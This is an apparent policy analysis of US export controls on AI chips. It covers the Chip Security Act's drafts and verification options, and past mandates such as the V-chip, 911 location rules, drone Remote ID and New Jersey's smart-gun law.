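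The duty can arise when a chip is moved. Amazon, for example, has to file monthly reports on the Trainium chips it ships to its own data center in Singapore. A duty could arise even for a chip bound for an American data center if its designer had it assembled into a server in Thailand, although exceptions for US companies and for manufacturing would probably apply.

Huawei's Ascend chips also exceed the thresholds, but most never leave China. US rules apply to them only through the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to some foreign-made goods produced with US technology. BIS would still have to enforce those rules inside China.

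A mandate limited to exports would bind vendors in proportion to how much they ship abroad. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell to foreign customers and would have to comply, as would Google once it sold TPUs overseas. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could leave the required features out of any chips they kept in the United States, though they might find it cheaper to build one version for every site. To reach the domestic chips that matter most for a training limit, Congress would have to apply the mandate to making, selling or operating chips, and could still use BIS's thresholds to define which chips it covers.

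### What the text can't settle

The regulation and a data sheet are enough to show that an H100 meets 3A090.a. They are less reliable for chips near a threshold, because the exporter usually classifies the chip and outsiders may lack the figures. CSET couldn't calculate the density of some chips because it couldn't find their die area, and it warned companies not to use its table for compliance. Under the January policy, an independent US laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment to China and confirm the chips' TPP and memory bandwidth, so BIS doesn't rely only on vendors' figures.

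The text also doesn't show which duties BIS enforces. In August 2026 the eCFR still listed a worldwide license requirement for 3A090.a chips. Read literally, it required Google to have a license or an exception to send a TPU to Germany. But BIS had announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which created the requirement, and later said it had never enforced the rule.

That announcement also caused confusion about sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. BIS had required licenses for those sales since November 2023, but the Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement to a different part of the regulations. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes industry confusion over whether the requirement still applied. BIS confirmed that it did in May 2026, a year after the announcement.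 If specialists could disagree for that long about who needed a license, a count of covered chips based on the regulations' text alone could be badly wrong.

A license requirement also doesn't necessarily keep chips out of China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that the January policy could let Chinese companies buy almost a million H200s, if China's government allowed the imports. They also warn that the license conditions would be hard to audit once the chips were in China. Location checks would be useful here because legally exported chips are easy to lose track of, and BIS could require the checks as a condition of the license.

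A statute that used the codes would also give BIS control over which vendors the law covered. The agency can revise the thresholds in a final rule without advance notice or public comment. If it raised them enough to allow H200 sales to China, slower chips such as Trainium2 would probably fall outside the definition too, and Amazon would no longer have to build in the features. Congress could prevent this by writing the thresholds into the law, but then it would have to pass an amendment whenever a vendor found a new way to stay just below them.

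## The Chip Security Act and the choice between required results and required designs

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some way of checking whether exported AI chips have ended up in China or another forbidden country. It is the main US bill that would bind every exporter of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia, AMD and Google. But under the June 2026 text, vendors might not have to add a feature to any chip, because Commerce could accept audits or a company's own attestations instead. Chips that stay in the United States would be exempt.

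### How the bill changed

The bill began in May 2025 as a requirement to verify chips' location. The best source for that version is a July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which shows deleted words beside their replacements. The original apparently gave Commerce 180 days to require exporters to have their chips "outfitted with" location verification mechanisms. It also required Commerce to study "workload verification methods" and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, which resemble metering and licensing.

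The July draft removed both from the study and extended the deadline to a year. It also changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which matters because an inspector can secure a chip without anyone altering it. The draft listed audits and company certifications as acceptable mechanisms alongside pinging.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, changed what must be verified from a chip's location to whether it has been diverted. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a longer text to the House defense bill.

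| Version | Deadline after enactment | What an exported chip must have | Limits on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 180 days | A mechanism, fitted to the chip, that verifies its location | Techniques feasible at enactment |
| July 2025 | One year | A mechanism that verifies its location, which may be an audit | Techniques feasible at enactment |
| March 2026 | One year | A mechanism that reliably verifies whether someone has illegally diverted it | Feasible techniques, "to the maximum extent practicable" |
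| June 2026 | One year | The same as in March | Feasible techniques, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support them |

Each revision gave Commerce or the companies more flexibility. The July draft required Commerce to impose any stronger mechanism it later judged appropriate, but under the June text Commerce "may" do so.

### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three chip measures, including the Chip Security Act, to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets US defense policy, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

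By mid-October, the House had passed its defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were meanwhile lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions.

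The bill's chances improved in November after news outlets reported that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. (Huang disputes that she was an agent.) Lawmakers and advocates said the news made chip legislation more likely to pass, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access to AI chips* (2026). Days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson described a growing consensus in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction in US Congress* (2026).

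On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass Defence Bill* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill, and that only Scott's approval was still needed. Congress has passed a defense authorization every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and its wording may differ from the June version.

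### What the June text requires of Commerce

Commerce would tell Congress within 210 days of enactment which mechanisms it recommends, after studying their cost and feasibility. It would propose regulations within 270 days and finish them within a year. If the president signs the defense bill in late December 2026, those deadlines fall in July, September and December 2027, which leaves about three months for public comments and revisions.

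The regulations would have to ensure that someone can reliably verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds. Pinging suits this requirement because it can rule out a country. The requirement is also narrower than the one in the July draft, which made license holders report credible information that a chip was anywhere other than the place named in their application. Under the June text, a chip moved from Malaysia to Thailand without permission would pass the check unless Commerce had listed Thailand.

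Commerce could accept four kinds of mechanism:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- regular attestations by a company that all its chips are accounted for
- pinging from a trusted server, using secure software or firmware
- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce finds gives "significant confidence"

Two limits in the text could considerably weaken the first regulations. Commerce can require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, and only to the extent that its own report recommends them. If officials recommended audits alone, no vendor would have to make its chips answer a ping. Nvidia has made a stronger rule more likely by deploying Fleet Intelligence before enactment, but the text doesn't specify whether a technique that is feasible for Nvidia counts as feasible for a startup.

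Under several "rules of construction", which limit how the text may be interpreted, nothing in it directs Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (making a chip stop working outside a permitted area) or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The July draft's wording was broader. It referred to any "hardware-based" location check, which might have included a ping signed with a key fused into the chip. The June wording leaves Commerce free to require pings that use keys already in the chip.

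These clauses also don't bar Commerce from requiring a kill switch. They only make clear that it doesn't have to, and the definition of a chip security mechanism still includes hardware. Commerce might therefore try to require hardware features in the later rounds, which follow assessments due within two years of enactment and then annually for three more years. Vendors would object that Congress had plainly signaled otherwise, but they might struggle to get a court to hear them because the June text adopts the export-control law's exemption from most ordinary judicial review.

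The June text also lets Commerce keep a record of where every covered chip abroad is and who is using it. The July draft would have let Commerce demand information for this record only from license holders, but the June text extends that power to cover anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or distributes the chips. The broader power could be as useful against smuggling as any feature, because Commerce could make resellers disclose which chips each customer received.

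### What each kind of vendor would owe

Nvidia, AMD and Intel would need an accepted mechanism for each data-center accelerator they export. The requirement would also apply when someone re-exports a chip or transfers it to a new user in the same foreign country, so it would cover many used chips when they are resold. It would not cover chips that are already abroad and stay with their owners, so most of the chips Nvidia has sold abroad would probably remain outside it for years.

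Nvidia could offer Fleet Intelligence as its mechanism, although the software can't attest Hopper chips. AMD and Intel could build something similar or rely on audits of their customers. Intel would have no obligations for its Xeon processors, because the June text excludes CPUs even if they meet the performance thresholds. A product that combines CPU and GPU cores in one package, such as AMD's MI300A, would probably still be covered, since the exclusion doesn't apply to GPUs "or similar products".

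For chips that an American cloud company runs, the easiest option is attestation, in which the company must show that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Amazon could do this for the Trainium chips in its Singapore data center, and Microsoft could do it for Nvidia GPUs in its own. Microsoft's attestation would satisfy a requirement on Nvidia's product, so Nvidia would not have to build anything.

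Google could attest for the TPUs it operates abroad, but it would be harder for Google to attest for those it has sold. If a foreign customer runs and repairs them, Google no longer has continuous control, so Commerce would need to rely on audits or pings. The text also allows attestations from any entity Commerce considers reliable, which could include the customer. But the condition about continuous control refers only to American companies and their subsidiaries, so it isn't clear what a foreign customer would have to prove.

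Startups would face the same general requirement as Nvidia, but Commerce may vary the mechanisms "by geographical region and by party", so it could let Cerebras rely on audits while requiring pings from Nvidia. This would make technical sense because Cerebras systems are large, and an inspector can count a few hundred of them quickly. It could also give the vendor with the lighter rule a commercial advantage, if buyers who dislike monitoring could avoid it by choosing that vendor.

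TSMC and other foundries would be exempt from the mechanism requirements unless they also designed the chip. Intel would therefore have duties for its own Gaudi accelerators but not for accelerators it manufactured for other companies. Network switches would also be exempt. But the June text covers products classified under 3A090, which includes high-bandwidth memory stacks sold separately. A memory stack can't respond to a ping, so Commerce would have to accept audits or use its power to adjust the definition.

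The duty applies to foreign designers only where US export controls do, and in practice Commerce can't make Huawei comply. If enough foreign chips not covered by the duty came onto the market, Commerce could waive any of the act's requirements. It would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers hadn't solved the problem. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

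Huawei's market share is small and most of its chips stay in China, so a waiver looks hard to justify now. But if Huawei, which is outside the system, later sold large numbers of chips in Malaysia, Commerce could release Nvidia, AMD and Google from the requirements there.

The act exempts chips inside the United States, so, like any mandate limited to exports, it would do almost nothing to enforce a limit on training. The exemption also leaves a gap for smugglers. A smuggler who buys GPUs from a reseller in Texas and ships them to China never declares an export, so nobody checks that the chips have the required mechanism. A vendor could close this gap by putting the same software on every chip, but the act doesn't require that.

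### Required results and required designs

The act mostly requires a result and leaves the method open, which suits chips with very different architectures. A rule that required Nvidia's attestation protocol, for example, would force every competitor to copy an interface that Nvidia designed for its own chips.

A single required design would be hard to apply even to Nvidia's products alone. If Commerce had written a detailed rule around Hopper in 2024, it might have had to change the rule for Blackwell within a year or two. New accelerators now appear about as often as Commerce can finish a major regulation under the act's schedule.

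It is hard to tell who has achieved a required result. Suppose a customer has 10,000 chips and has secretly sent 100 of them to China. An auditor who checks a random sample of 300 chips has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But if the audit happens once a year, the customer could send the chips away the day after it and nobody would notice until the next one. The customer could also borrow 100 identical chips for the day to pass the audit, if the auditor didn't check serial numbers.

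A daily ping would reveal the same loss within a day or so, because 100 chips would stop replying. It would also produce false alarms every time a server broke, and a customer who had extracted the chips' keys could defeat it completely. An annual attestation from Amazon might be better than either method, but one from a shell company might be nearly worthless. The June text doesn't define "reliable verification", so there is no obvious way to rank these methods by it.

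Commerce could make audits and pings comparable by setting a numerical test, such as a 90 percent chance of detecting within 30 days that a customer has diverted 1 percent of its chips. A vendor could then meet the test with frequent small audits, daily pings or a mixture. An annual audit would fail even if it checked every chip, because a chip could be missing for most of a year before the auditor came.

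Security against deliberate cheating is harder to express in one number, but one candidate is the cost of tampering with or circumventing a method on a large scale, which the act requires Commerce to estimate in its later assessments. Few smugglers would spend $50,000 to extract the key from a $30,000 chip, but the ping offers little protection if each extraction after the first costs $500. These estimates would be a fair basis for comparing AMD's method with Nvidia's, but the first assessment isn't due until two years after enactment, a year after the first regulations. Commerce would do better to make the estimates before it decides which methods to accept.

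A required design is quicker to inspect, because a small team at BIS could send every vendor's chips the same challenge. It also protects startups in one respect, since they would know exactly what to build and wouldn't have to persuade officials that their own approach was good enough. Unlike a large company, a firm with fifty engineers may not be able to spend months arguing about equivalence.

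Commerce could get much of both benefits by publishing one ping protocol as a default. A vendor that used it would comply automatically, while a vendor with an unusual chip could use another method that passed the numerical test. The June text seems to allow this, because Commerce may vary the mechanisms by party and accept combinations of them. A required result with a default design is probably the better choice for tracing exported chips, but it would be a weaker choice for metering, where an inspector has to add up counts from different vendors.

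### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection is now much weaker, because the bill accepts audits, which are neither new nor untested, and Fleet Intelligence is in use. Fleet Intelligence's security against a dishonest owner can still fairly be called untested.

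Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia privately disagreed with its trade association about whether chip tracking is feasible. In an MIT Technology Review interview, summarized in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he recalled the company's representatives reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

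Foster has a stake in the bill, so his account alone would be weak evidence. Nvidia's announcement on November 30, less than three weeks later, makes his account much more believable, but it concerns only one company. AMD could truthfully say that it needs more time, and a startup could have better grounds for saying so. The act's provision for different mechanisms answers this objection more directly than Nvidia's engineering does.

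In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang (2026) also told the Senate Banking Committee that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together. His description of the problem is reasonable, and it is also a good argument for a law that covers every vendor. Huang did not endorse the Chip Security Act in the statement.

Some opponents object to attaching the Chip Security Act to a defense bill as much as to the Act's contents. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) calls for a defense bill without measures that could harm the AI chip industry. Putting a technical regulation into a must-pass bill reduces the chance that Congress will examine it closely, but a House committee had already considered and passed the Act separately, and successive drafts had met many of the industry's concerns. The competitiveness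 waiver, the exemption for American data centers and the protection against compulsory kill switches all reduce the burden on vendors.

Foreign governments may be harder to satisfy. Beijing denounced the three chip measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow. That complaint applies better to the MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking equipment than to a check on where exported chips are. Friendly countries could raise a more practical problem, since some require certain data to stay within their borders and an American record of their chips would send data abroad. The June text directs Commerce to propose flexible arrangements for such countries, but more exceptions would make it easier for smugglers to choose where to buy.

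Supporters worry instead that the bill requires too little. Faisal reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs it, has described its aim as having exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country" they go to. The June text doesn't guarantee any tag. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random or unannounced, which gives the owner time to move evidence before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors avoid this with short-notice visits. Commerce can fix this by requiring surprise audits in its regulations, which the text allows.

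Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long for a technology that changes so quickly, and suspects that industry pressure extended them. The deadlines are maximums, so Commerce could act sooner. Extending the deadline from 180 days to a year makes sense if Commerce will consult and test several vendors' methods, but is hard to defend if the result is an annual audit, which BIS could begin almost immediately.

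Foster wants to go further. Newsroom America reports that he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 under which an advanced GPU would need a license to operate, and the license would be verified before the chip could connect. This is close to the licensing that the Chip Security Act's drafters dropped from their study in July 2025, and it would require a particular kind of mechanism rather than just a result. The bill, as Foster has described it, would apply to GPUs, so unless the text defines them broadly, Google could keep running TPUs without a license.

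## Past mandates that put a feature in every manufacturer's product

Governments in the United States have previously required whole industries to build a feature into their products. Six cases, involving televisions, audio recorders, mobile phones, drones and handguns, suggest that a regulator can get a cheap feature into almost every new product if it has clear legal power over sales and the industry agrees on a technical standard. The cases give less reason to expect that owners will use the feature or that the rule will keep up with changes in the products. None of these mandates had to work against an owner with the money and skill of an AI company or a government, so they are a poor guide to how well a feature on AI chips would resist tampering.

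### One agency, two television rules

The V-chip reads a rating sent with a television program and blocks the program if a parent has excluded that rating. Congress required it in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and left the details to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC's *Technical Requirements To Enable Blocking of Video Programming Based on Program Ratings* (1998) applied to every manufacturer of televisions with screens of 13 inches or more. Half of a company's models had to have the feature by July 1999, and all of them by January 2000.

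This rule was design-prescriptive because every set had to read ratings in a format defined by two industry standards. The FCC asked whether it should allow other formats, and nobody proposed one. Manufacturers objected to the original deadlines because designing a television took 18 to 24 months. The FCC gave them an extra year for the first half of their models and an extra six months for the rest. Cost was hardly an issue, since manufacturers expected the V-chip to add less than a dollar to the cost of a set, according to the FCC's guide for consumers.

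The FCC didn't make companies test the V-chip's blocking, reasoning that they could easily confirm it while designing the set. That worked less well after television went digital and new FCC technical standards took effect in March 2006. TV Technology's *FCC proposes $7.74 million forfeiture for violation of DTV V-Chip rule* reports that the agency received a complaint about sets made by Funai in July 2007. The FCC's *DTV V-Chip Enforcement Actions* lists 11 companies it had acted against by July 2009, including LG, Panasonic, Philips and Vizio. So the industry's largest firms could get a one-dollar feature wrong, and the FCC found out only after the sets were on sale.

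The FCC's *In the Matter of Funai Corporation, Inc* (2008) recounts that Funai first told investigators its televisions couldn't block programs at all, then said it had misunderstood the question. The sets could block programs under the existing ratings, but they didn't meet a more open-ended requirement to be able to respond if the rating system changed. Funai settled for $335,000 and agreed to offer customers an upgrade.

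Having a V-chip at home did not lead most parents to use it. Jordan and Woodard (2003), in *Parents’ Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children’s Television Use*, gave 110 families in the Philadelphia area a television with a V-chip and followed them for a year. Seventy percent never used the chip, and only 8 percent had it switched on at the end. More than a third said their set couldn't block programs by rating, although the researchers had told them that it could. Programming the chip meant going through at least five menus, and several families skipped the final step of setting a password, so their settings had no effect.

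Parents in national surveys behaved similarly. In 2001, 7 percent of all parents used the V-chip, according to KFF's *New V-Chip and TV Ratings Study Release* (2001). The Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011) reports that the figure had reached only 15 percent by 2007, even though two-thirds of parents said that year that they were very concerned about what children saw in the media.

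Jordan and Woodard then set up the chip themselves for 28 families, who agreed to leave it on for a month. Afterwards, 23 of the mothers said they were very or somewhat likely to keep using it, and two said they weren't. Because these families had volunteered, the result probably overstates how willing most parents would be to keep using the chip, but it suggests that the default setting mattered more than parents' dislike of the feature.

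The FCC's other television mandate never took effect. In November 2003, according to Converge Digest, the agency ordered makers of equipment that could receive digital broadcasts to support the "broadcast flag" by July 1, 2005. The flag was a code in the broadcast that would stop a receiver from redistributing the program. Manufacturers would have had to support it even though broadcasters could choose not to send it.

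Nine library and consumer groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit's *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al* (2005) struck the rule down on May 6, eight weeks before the deadline. As a result, nobody ever had to check compliance. The flag controlled what a receiver did after the broadcast was over, and the FCC had cited no specific law that let it regulate that. According to the opinion's text on FindLaw, the agency relied entirely on its general, "ancillary" powers. The court held that agencies "may issue regulations only pursuant to authority delegated to them by Congress", as quoted in JURIST's *Broadcast flag ruling [DC Circuit]* (2005).

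The FCC issued both rules, and they covered much the same products, but Congress had explicitly ordered only the V-chip. BIS's chip controls rest on a law about exports, so if BIS tried to require meters in chips that never leave the United States, it would be in a position like the FCC's in 2003.

### Rules that products outgrew

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated digital recorders, which could make perfect copies of music. The U.S. Code's *Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media* bars anyone from importing, making or distributing a recorder that lacks the Serial Copy Management System or a system that works the same way. The system allows digital copies of an original recording but blocks digital copies of those copies.

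The act was a bargain in which copyright owners got the copying limit and a royalty on recorders, and recorder makers got protection from certain lawsuits. The U.S. Congress report on the bill shows that a Senate committee's draft already contained all of these elements. Copyright owners did much of the enforcement, since they could sue for up to $2,500 for each device that broke the rule.

The act covered machines whose main purpose was recording audio, and people soon began copying music on computers instead. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, was not a digital audio recorder under the act, largely because it took its music from a computer's hard drive. Its maker therefore didn't have to build in the copying limit or pay the royalty. Most of the copying moved to machines that the act didn't cover, even though recorders could comply fully.

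The V-chip rule has a similar gap. It covers computers with a television tuner, but the FCC left out computers that receive video over the internet. In a 2024 industry survey, 87 percent of parents said their children had streamed shows in the past two weeks, and 51 percent said their children had watched a live show on broadcast, cable or satellite television (Motion Picture Association, National Association of Broadcasters and NCTA, *Joint Comments re TV Ratings System and the Oversight Monitoring Board*, 2026).

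That survey also found that 40 percent of parents used either a V-chip or the controls on their cable or satellite system, and 59 percent used controls on phones, apps or streaming services. The first figure combines different technologies, so it is weak evidence that V-chip use has grown. The second figure shows that services outside the V-chip mandate offered controls anyway, and that more parents used them. Nearly three decades after its V-chip rule, the FCC (2026) was still asking whether the public knew what a V-chip could do.

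A mandate that listed types of product could miss new AI chips in the same way. BIS's definition is less vulnerable because it relies on computing speed, so it can cover new kinds of accelerator that nobody foresaw. But the Chip Security Act's exemption for CPUs could become a gap like the one that computers opened in the 1992 act.

### Emergency calls and drones

A 911 dispatcher needs help finding a mobile caller, who could be anywhere. In 1996 the FCC adopted rules on how accurately these callers must be located, and it revised them in 1999. The rules applied to mobile carriers, which hold FCC licenses to run their networks, and not to phone makers. A carrier could calculate a caller's position from signals at its towers or get it from the phone, for example with a satellite receiver.

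This was a performance rule, but the target depended on the method. Carriers that used their networks had to locate 67 percent of calls to within 100 meters and 95 percent to within 300. For methods based in the phone, the distances were 50 and 150 meters. The FCC let the two technologies compete without requiring the same accuracy from both, but it had to know a good deal about each to set the numbers.

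The targets did not specify where a carrier had to meet them. Suppose 90 percent of a carrier's calls come from cities, and it locates 75 percent of those to within 100 meters but none of its rural calls. Its overall rate is 67.5 percent, just enough to meet the target. APCO, the association of emergency communications officials, asked the FCC to apply the targets separately to the area served by each emergency call center, according to a 2010 FCC document. APCO had also worked with call centers to field-test the location data they received, according to its *FCC Accuracy Requirements for Wireless Carriers*.

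The FCC (2011) eventually required carriers themselves to test location accuracy for outdoor calls periodically and share the results with call centers, state 911 offices and the FCC, subject to confidentiality safeguards. After an advisory group had tested competing indoor technologies (CSRIC, *Indoor Location Test Bed Report*, 2013), the FCC (2015) set rising targets for all wireless 911 calls, including indoor ones. Carriers had to provide a usable indoor location or a position within 50 meters for 50 percent of calls within three years, 70 percent within five and 80 percent within six. Regional carriers could get more time for the last two targets.

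Locating callers vertically was harder still. The FCC (2014) proposed that carriers locate 67 percent of indoor callers to within 3 meters vertically after three years, and 80 percent after five. In 2015 it instead told the national carriers to work out what was achievable using an independently run test bed. The FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2020) set the final target at 3 meters for 80 percent of indoor calls from phones that could measure height. National carriers had until April 2021, seven years after the original proposal, to deploy technology that met it in the 25 largest markets. They could also comply by providing a "dispatchable" location, such as a street address and apartment number.

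The FCC extended and tightened its caller-location requirements for more than two decades without making every company use the same technology. It could do that because engineers can place a phone at a known spot, make a call and measure the error in the reported location. Phone companies also only had to make the system work for callers who wanted to be found.

Remote ID for drones is closer to what BIS might want from a chip, since the operator may prefer not to take part. A Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule issued in January 2021 requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location. The rule sets minimum performance requirements, and manufacturers must build their drones by a method the FAA has accepted. Home-built drones and US government drones are exempt from the production requirements.

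The FAA's remote identification rule for drones took effect in April 2021, but for more than a year manufacturers had no accepted method of complying. The standards body ASTM submitted one on May 13, 2022, according to an FAA notice that Unmanned Airspace quotes. The FAA accepted it 90 days later, with additions of its own, in *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2022). Manufacturers then had about five weeks until their September 16 deadline, and the FAA gave them a grace period until December.

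The accepted method builds on an existing drone-identification standard and makes some of its options mandatory, according to the ASTM text. It also describes the minimum tests a manufacturer must run before declaring that its drone complies. A manufacturer could propose a different method, but using one the FAA has already accepted is much less work. A performance rule can therefore steer an industry toward a single design, and the regulator should expect to spend a year or more getting that design ready.

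### The smart gun that nobody wanted to sell first

In 2002, New Jersey tried to mandate smart guns, which are meant to fire only for an authorized user, before anyone in the United States was selling them. Under the state's law, once a smart gun was available anywhere in the country, New Jersey dealers would have 30 months to switch to selling only smart handguns, according to MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014). Handguns for the police were exempt.

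The countdown to ending ordinary handgun sales in New Jersey would start once one manufacturer delivered one production model of a smart gun to a licensed dealer in any state, according to the New Jersey Attorney General's *Attorney General’s Report to the Governor and the Legislature* (2014). Opponents of the mandate therefore had a strong reason to stop any dealer, even one outside New Jersey, from stocking a smart gun. In 2014, a Maryland shop dropped its plan to sell one after receiving death threats.

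The gun, the Armatix iP1, fires only when it is near a special wristwatch. It was on sale in Europe at the time but not in American stores, which MPR News attributes partly to the New Jersey law. Many gun owners also doubted that the technology was reliable and might not have bought the gun even without the law.

In November 2014 the attorney general decided that the law had not been triggered. According to NRA-ILA (2023), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, the iP1 didn't meet the legal definition of a personalized handgun because anyone could fire it if the watch was within range. The decision came 12 years after the law passed, so a manufacturer couldn't have known in advance whether its product would make the law binding on everyone else.

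New Jersey's smart gun mandate was law from 2003 to 2019 but never took effect, according to Giffords' *Smart Guns in New Jersey*. Giffords, which campaigns for gun control, and NRA-ILA, which campaigns against it, agree that the law failed. Its replacement requires dealers to offer at least one smart gun from an approved list and lets them keep selling ordinary guns. A state commission has since set the standards for that list, according to the New Jersey Attorney General's *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized ‘smart’ handguns*.

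Armatix might have benefited from the original mandate, since every handgun buyer in New Jersey would have needed a product like its own. Other manufacturers, dealers and buyers stood to lose, and they could put pressure on whoever sold such a gun first. The same could happen with AI chips if a law required all vendors to add secure meters within 30 months of the first one going on sale. Nvidia might welcome a duty on its competitors, but its customers would have a reason to punish it for going first. A fixed date, like the V-chip's, avoids this problem.

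### How the six cases compare

| Mandate | Regulator and legal power | What companies needed permission to do | Agreed test | Left out | Did users want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-chip | FCC, under an explicit statute | Sell televisions | Industry standard, but no required blocking test | Internet video | In principle, but few used it |
| Serial copy management | No single enforcer; explicit statute | Make, import or distribute digital recorders | Named system or an equivalent | Computers | No, it limited copying |
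| 911 location | FCC, through its power over licensed carriers | Run a mobile network | Field tests, then a test bed | Indoor accuracy, at first | Yes |
| Broadcast flag | FCC, without the necessary power | Sell digital receivers | Never used | Devices without digital tuners | No, it limited sharing |
| Remote ID | FAA, under aviation law | Produce drones | Accepted standard and a manufacturer's declaration | Home-built and US government drones | Mostly no |
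| Smart guns | New Jersey, under a state statute | Sell handguns in the state | Attorney general's reading of a definition | Police handguns | Few did |

These six cases are useful mainly for identifying what went wrong, especially where two cases are alike in most respects, as with the FCC's television rules. The cases are too few and their products too different to show how often mandates succeed.

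These mandates don't show that either performance-based or design-prescriptive rules are better in general. The V-chip's fixed design let the FCC cover every new model within two years of adopting the rule, but the agency had to write new standards for digital television. The 911 rules allowed competing methods and grew stricter over time, but they led to long arguments about measurement. Funai's sets followed the specified rating format but didn't meet the requirement to adapt to future changes, which suggests that companies find a detailed specification easier to meet than a general duty to be adaptable. Commerce could expect similar mistakes if it told chip vendors only that their location checks must keep up with new methods of cheating.

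The V-chip illustrates the difference between having a feature and using it. Even if a law required every accelerator to be able to answer a location check, an operator could still switch the software off, as Nvidia's tool allows. A mandate on chips should therefore require that a verifier receive replies and that owners explain any missing ones.

The dispute over rural 911 calls also has a close parallel in chip location checks. Suppose a vendor's check works on 99 percent of the chips at large, honest cloud companies and on 10 percent of those sold through obscure resellers. If the large companies have 90 percent of the chips, the overall success rate is about 90 percent, even though the check mostly fails where smuggling is most likely. Commerce should set its target for each customer, or at least for each type of customer, rather than accept an average across all of a vendor's exports.

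User demand made some of these mandates easier, but it wasn't needed to get the features installed. Few buyers would have chosen a recorder because it blocked copies of copies. Manufacturers accepted that limit in a deal that protected them from lawsuits. Chip vendors might similarly accept location checks in exchange for easier export licenses. Demand matters more when the owner has to keep the feature working. Nvidia's warnings about failing hardware should help with that, at least among honest customers.

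### Where the comparison with AI chips breaks down

The most serious difference is who would try to get around the feature. The V-chip had to resist a child, and even then mothers in Jordan and Woodard's study pointed out that the average family had four televisions, so a determined child could use one without a V-chip. An AI developer with a second vendor's unmetered chips could likewise use those instead, and it also has engineers who could attack the feature directly. The success of the 911 rules is no evidence that a feature can withstand this kind of attack, since somebody who calls for an ambulance has no reason to fake their location.

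Other differences make chips easier to regulate. Five designers account for almost the entire market, so a regulator could examine every important design before sale instead of waiting for complaints as the FCC did. AI chips are also few enough and valuable enough that officials could record each one by serial number, which would have been impractical for televisions. A feature that costs a few dollars would add almost nothing to a chip's price, although secure meters may cost far more than that to develop.

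The stock of AI chips also turns over faster than the stock of televisions. By July 2001, two years after the V-chip requirement began to take effect, only 40 percent of parents owned a television with a V-chip. At current growth rates, if every new AI chip had a required feature, chips with that feature would provide most of the world's AI computing capacity within about a year.

All six mandates relied on a government's control of its own market. The FCC could keep a noncompliant television out of American stores, fine the company that made it and demand a repair. BIS would need a chip's feature to keep working in another country, possibly in a data center owned by that country's government, where American officials can't fine anyone and need permission to enter.

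## Foundries, packaging and memory suppliers as points of enforcement

Almost every AI chip designer outside China depends on the same few factories, so a rule on those factories could bind designers that would never adopt a governance feature voluntarily. BIS has used foundries in a similar way since January 2025, when it told them to treat most advanced processors as controlled AI chips unless a trusted company vouched for them. Such a rule could stop chips without a required feature from leaving the factory. It couldn't keep the feature working afterwards, and it would have little effect on Huawei, which increasingly relies on Chinese factories.

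### How few suppliers there are

TSMC dominates advanced chipmaking, and its main rivals outside China are Samsung and Intel. Nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Samsung is on both lists, so a regulator could cover advanced fabrication and memory by supervising five companies.

Packaging is less concentrated. BIS's January 2025 list of trusted packagers has 24 companies, including all three foundries and specialists such as ASE and Amkor. Far fewer companies can do the advanced packaging that joins a large processor to HBM, and TSMC does much of that work.

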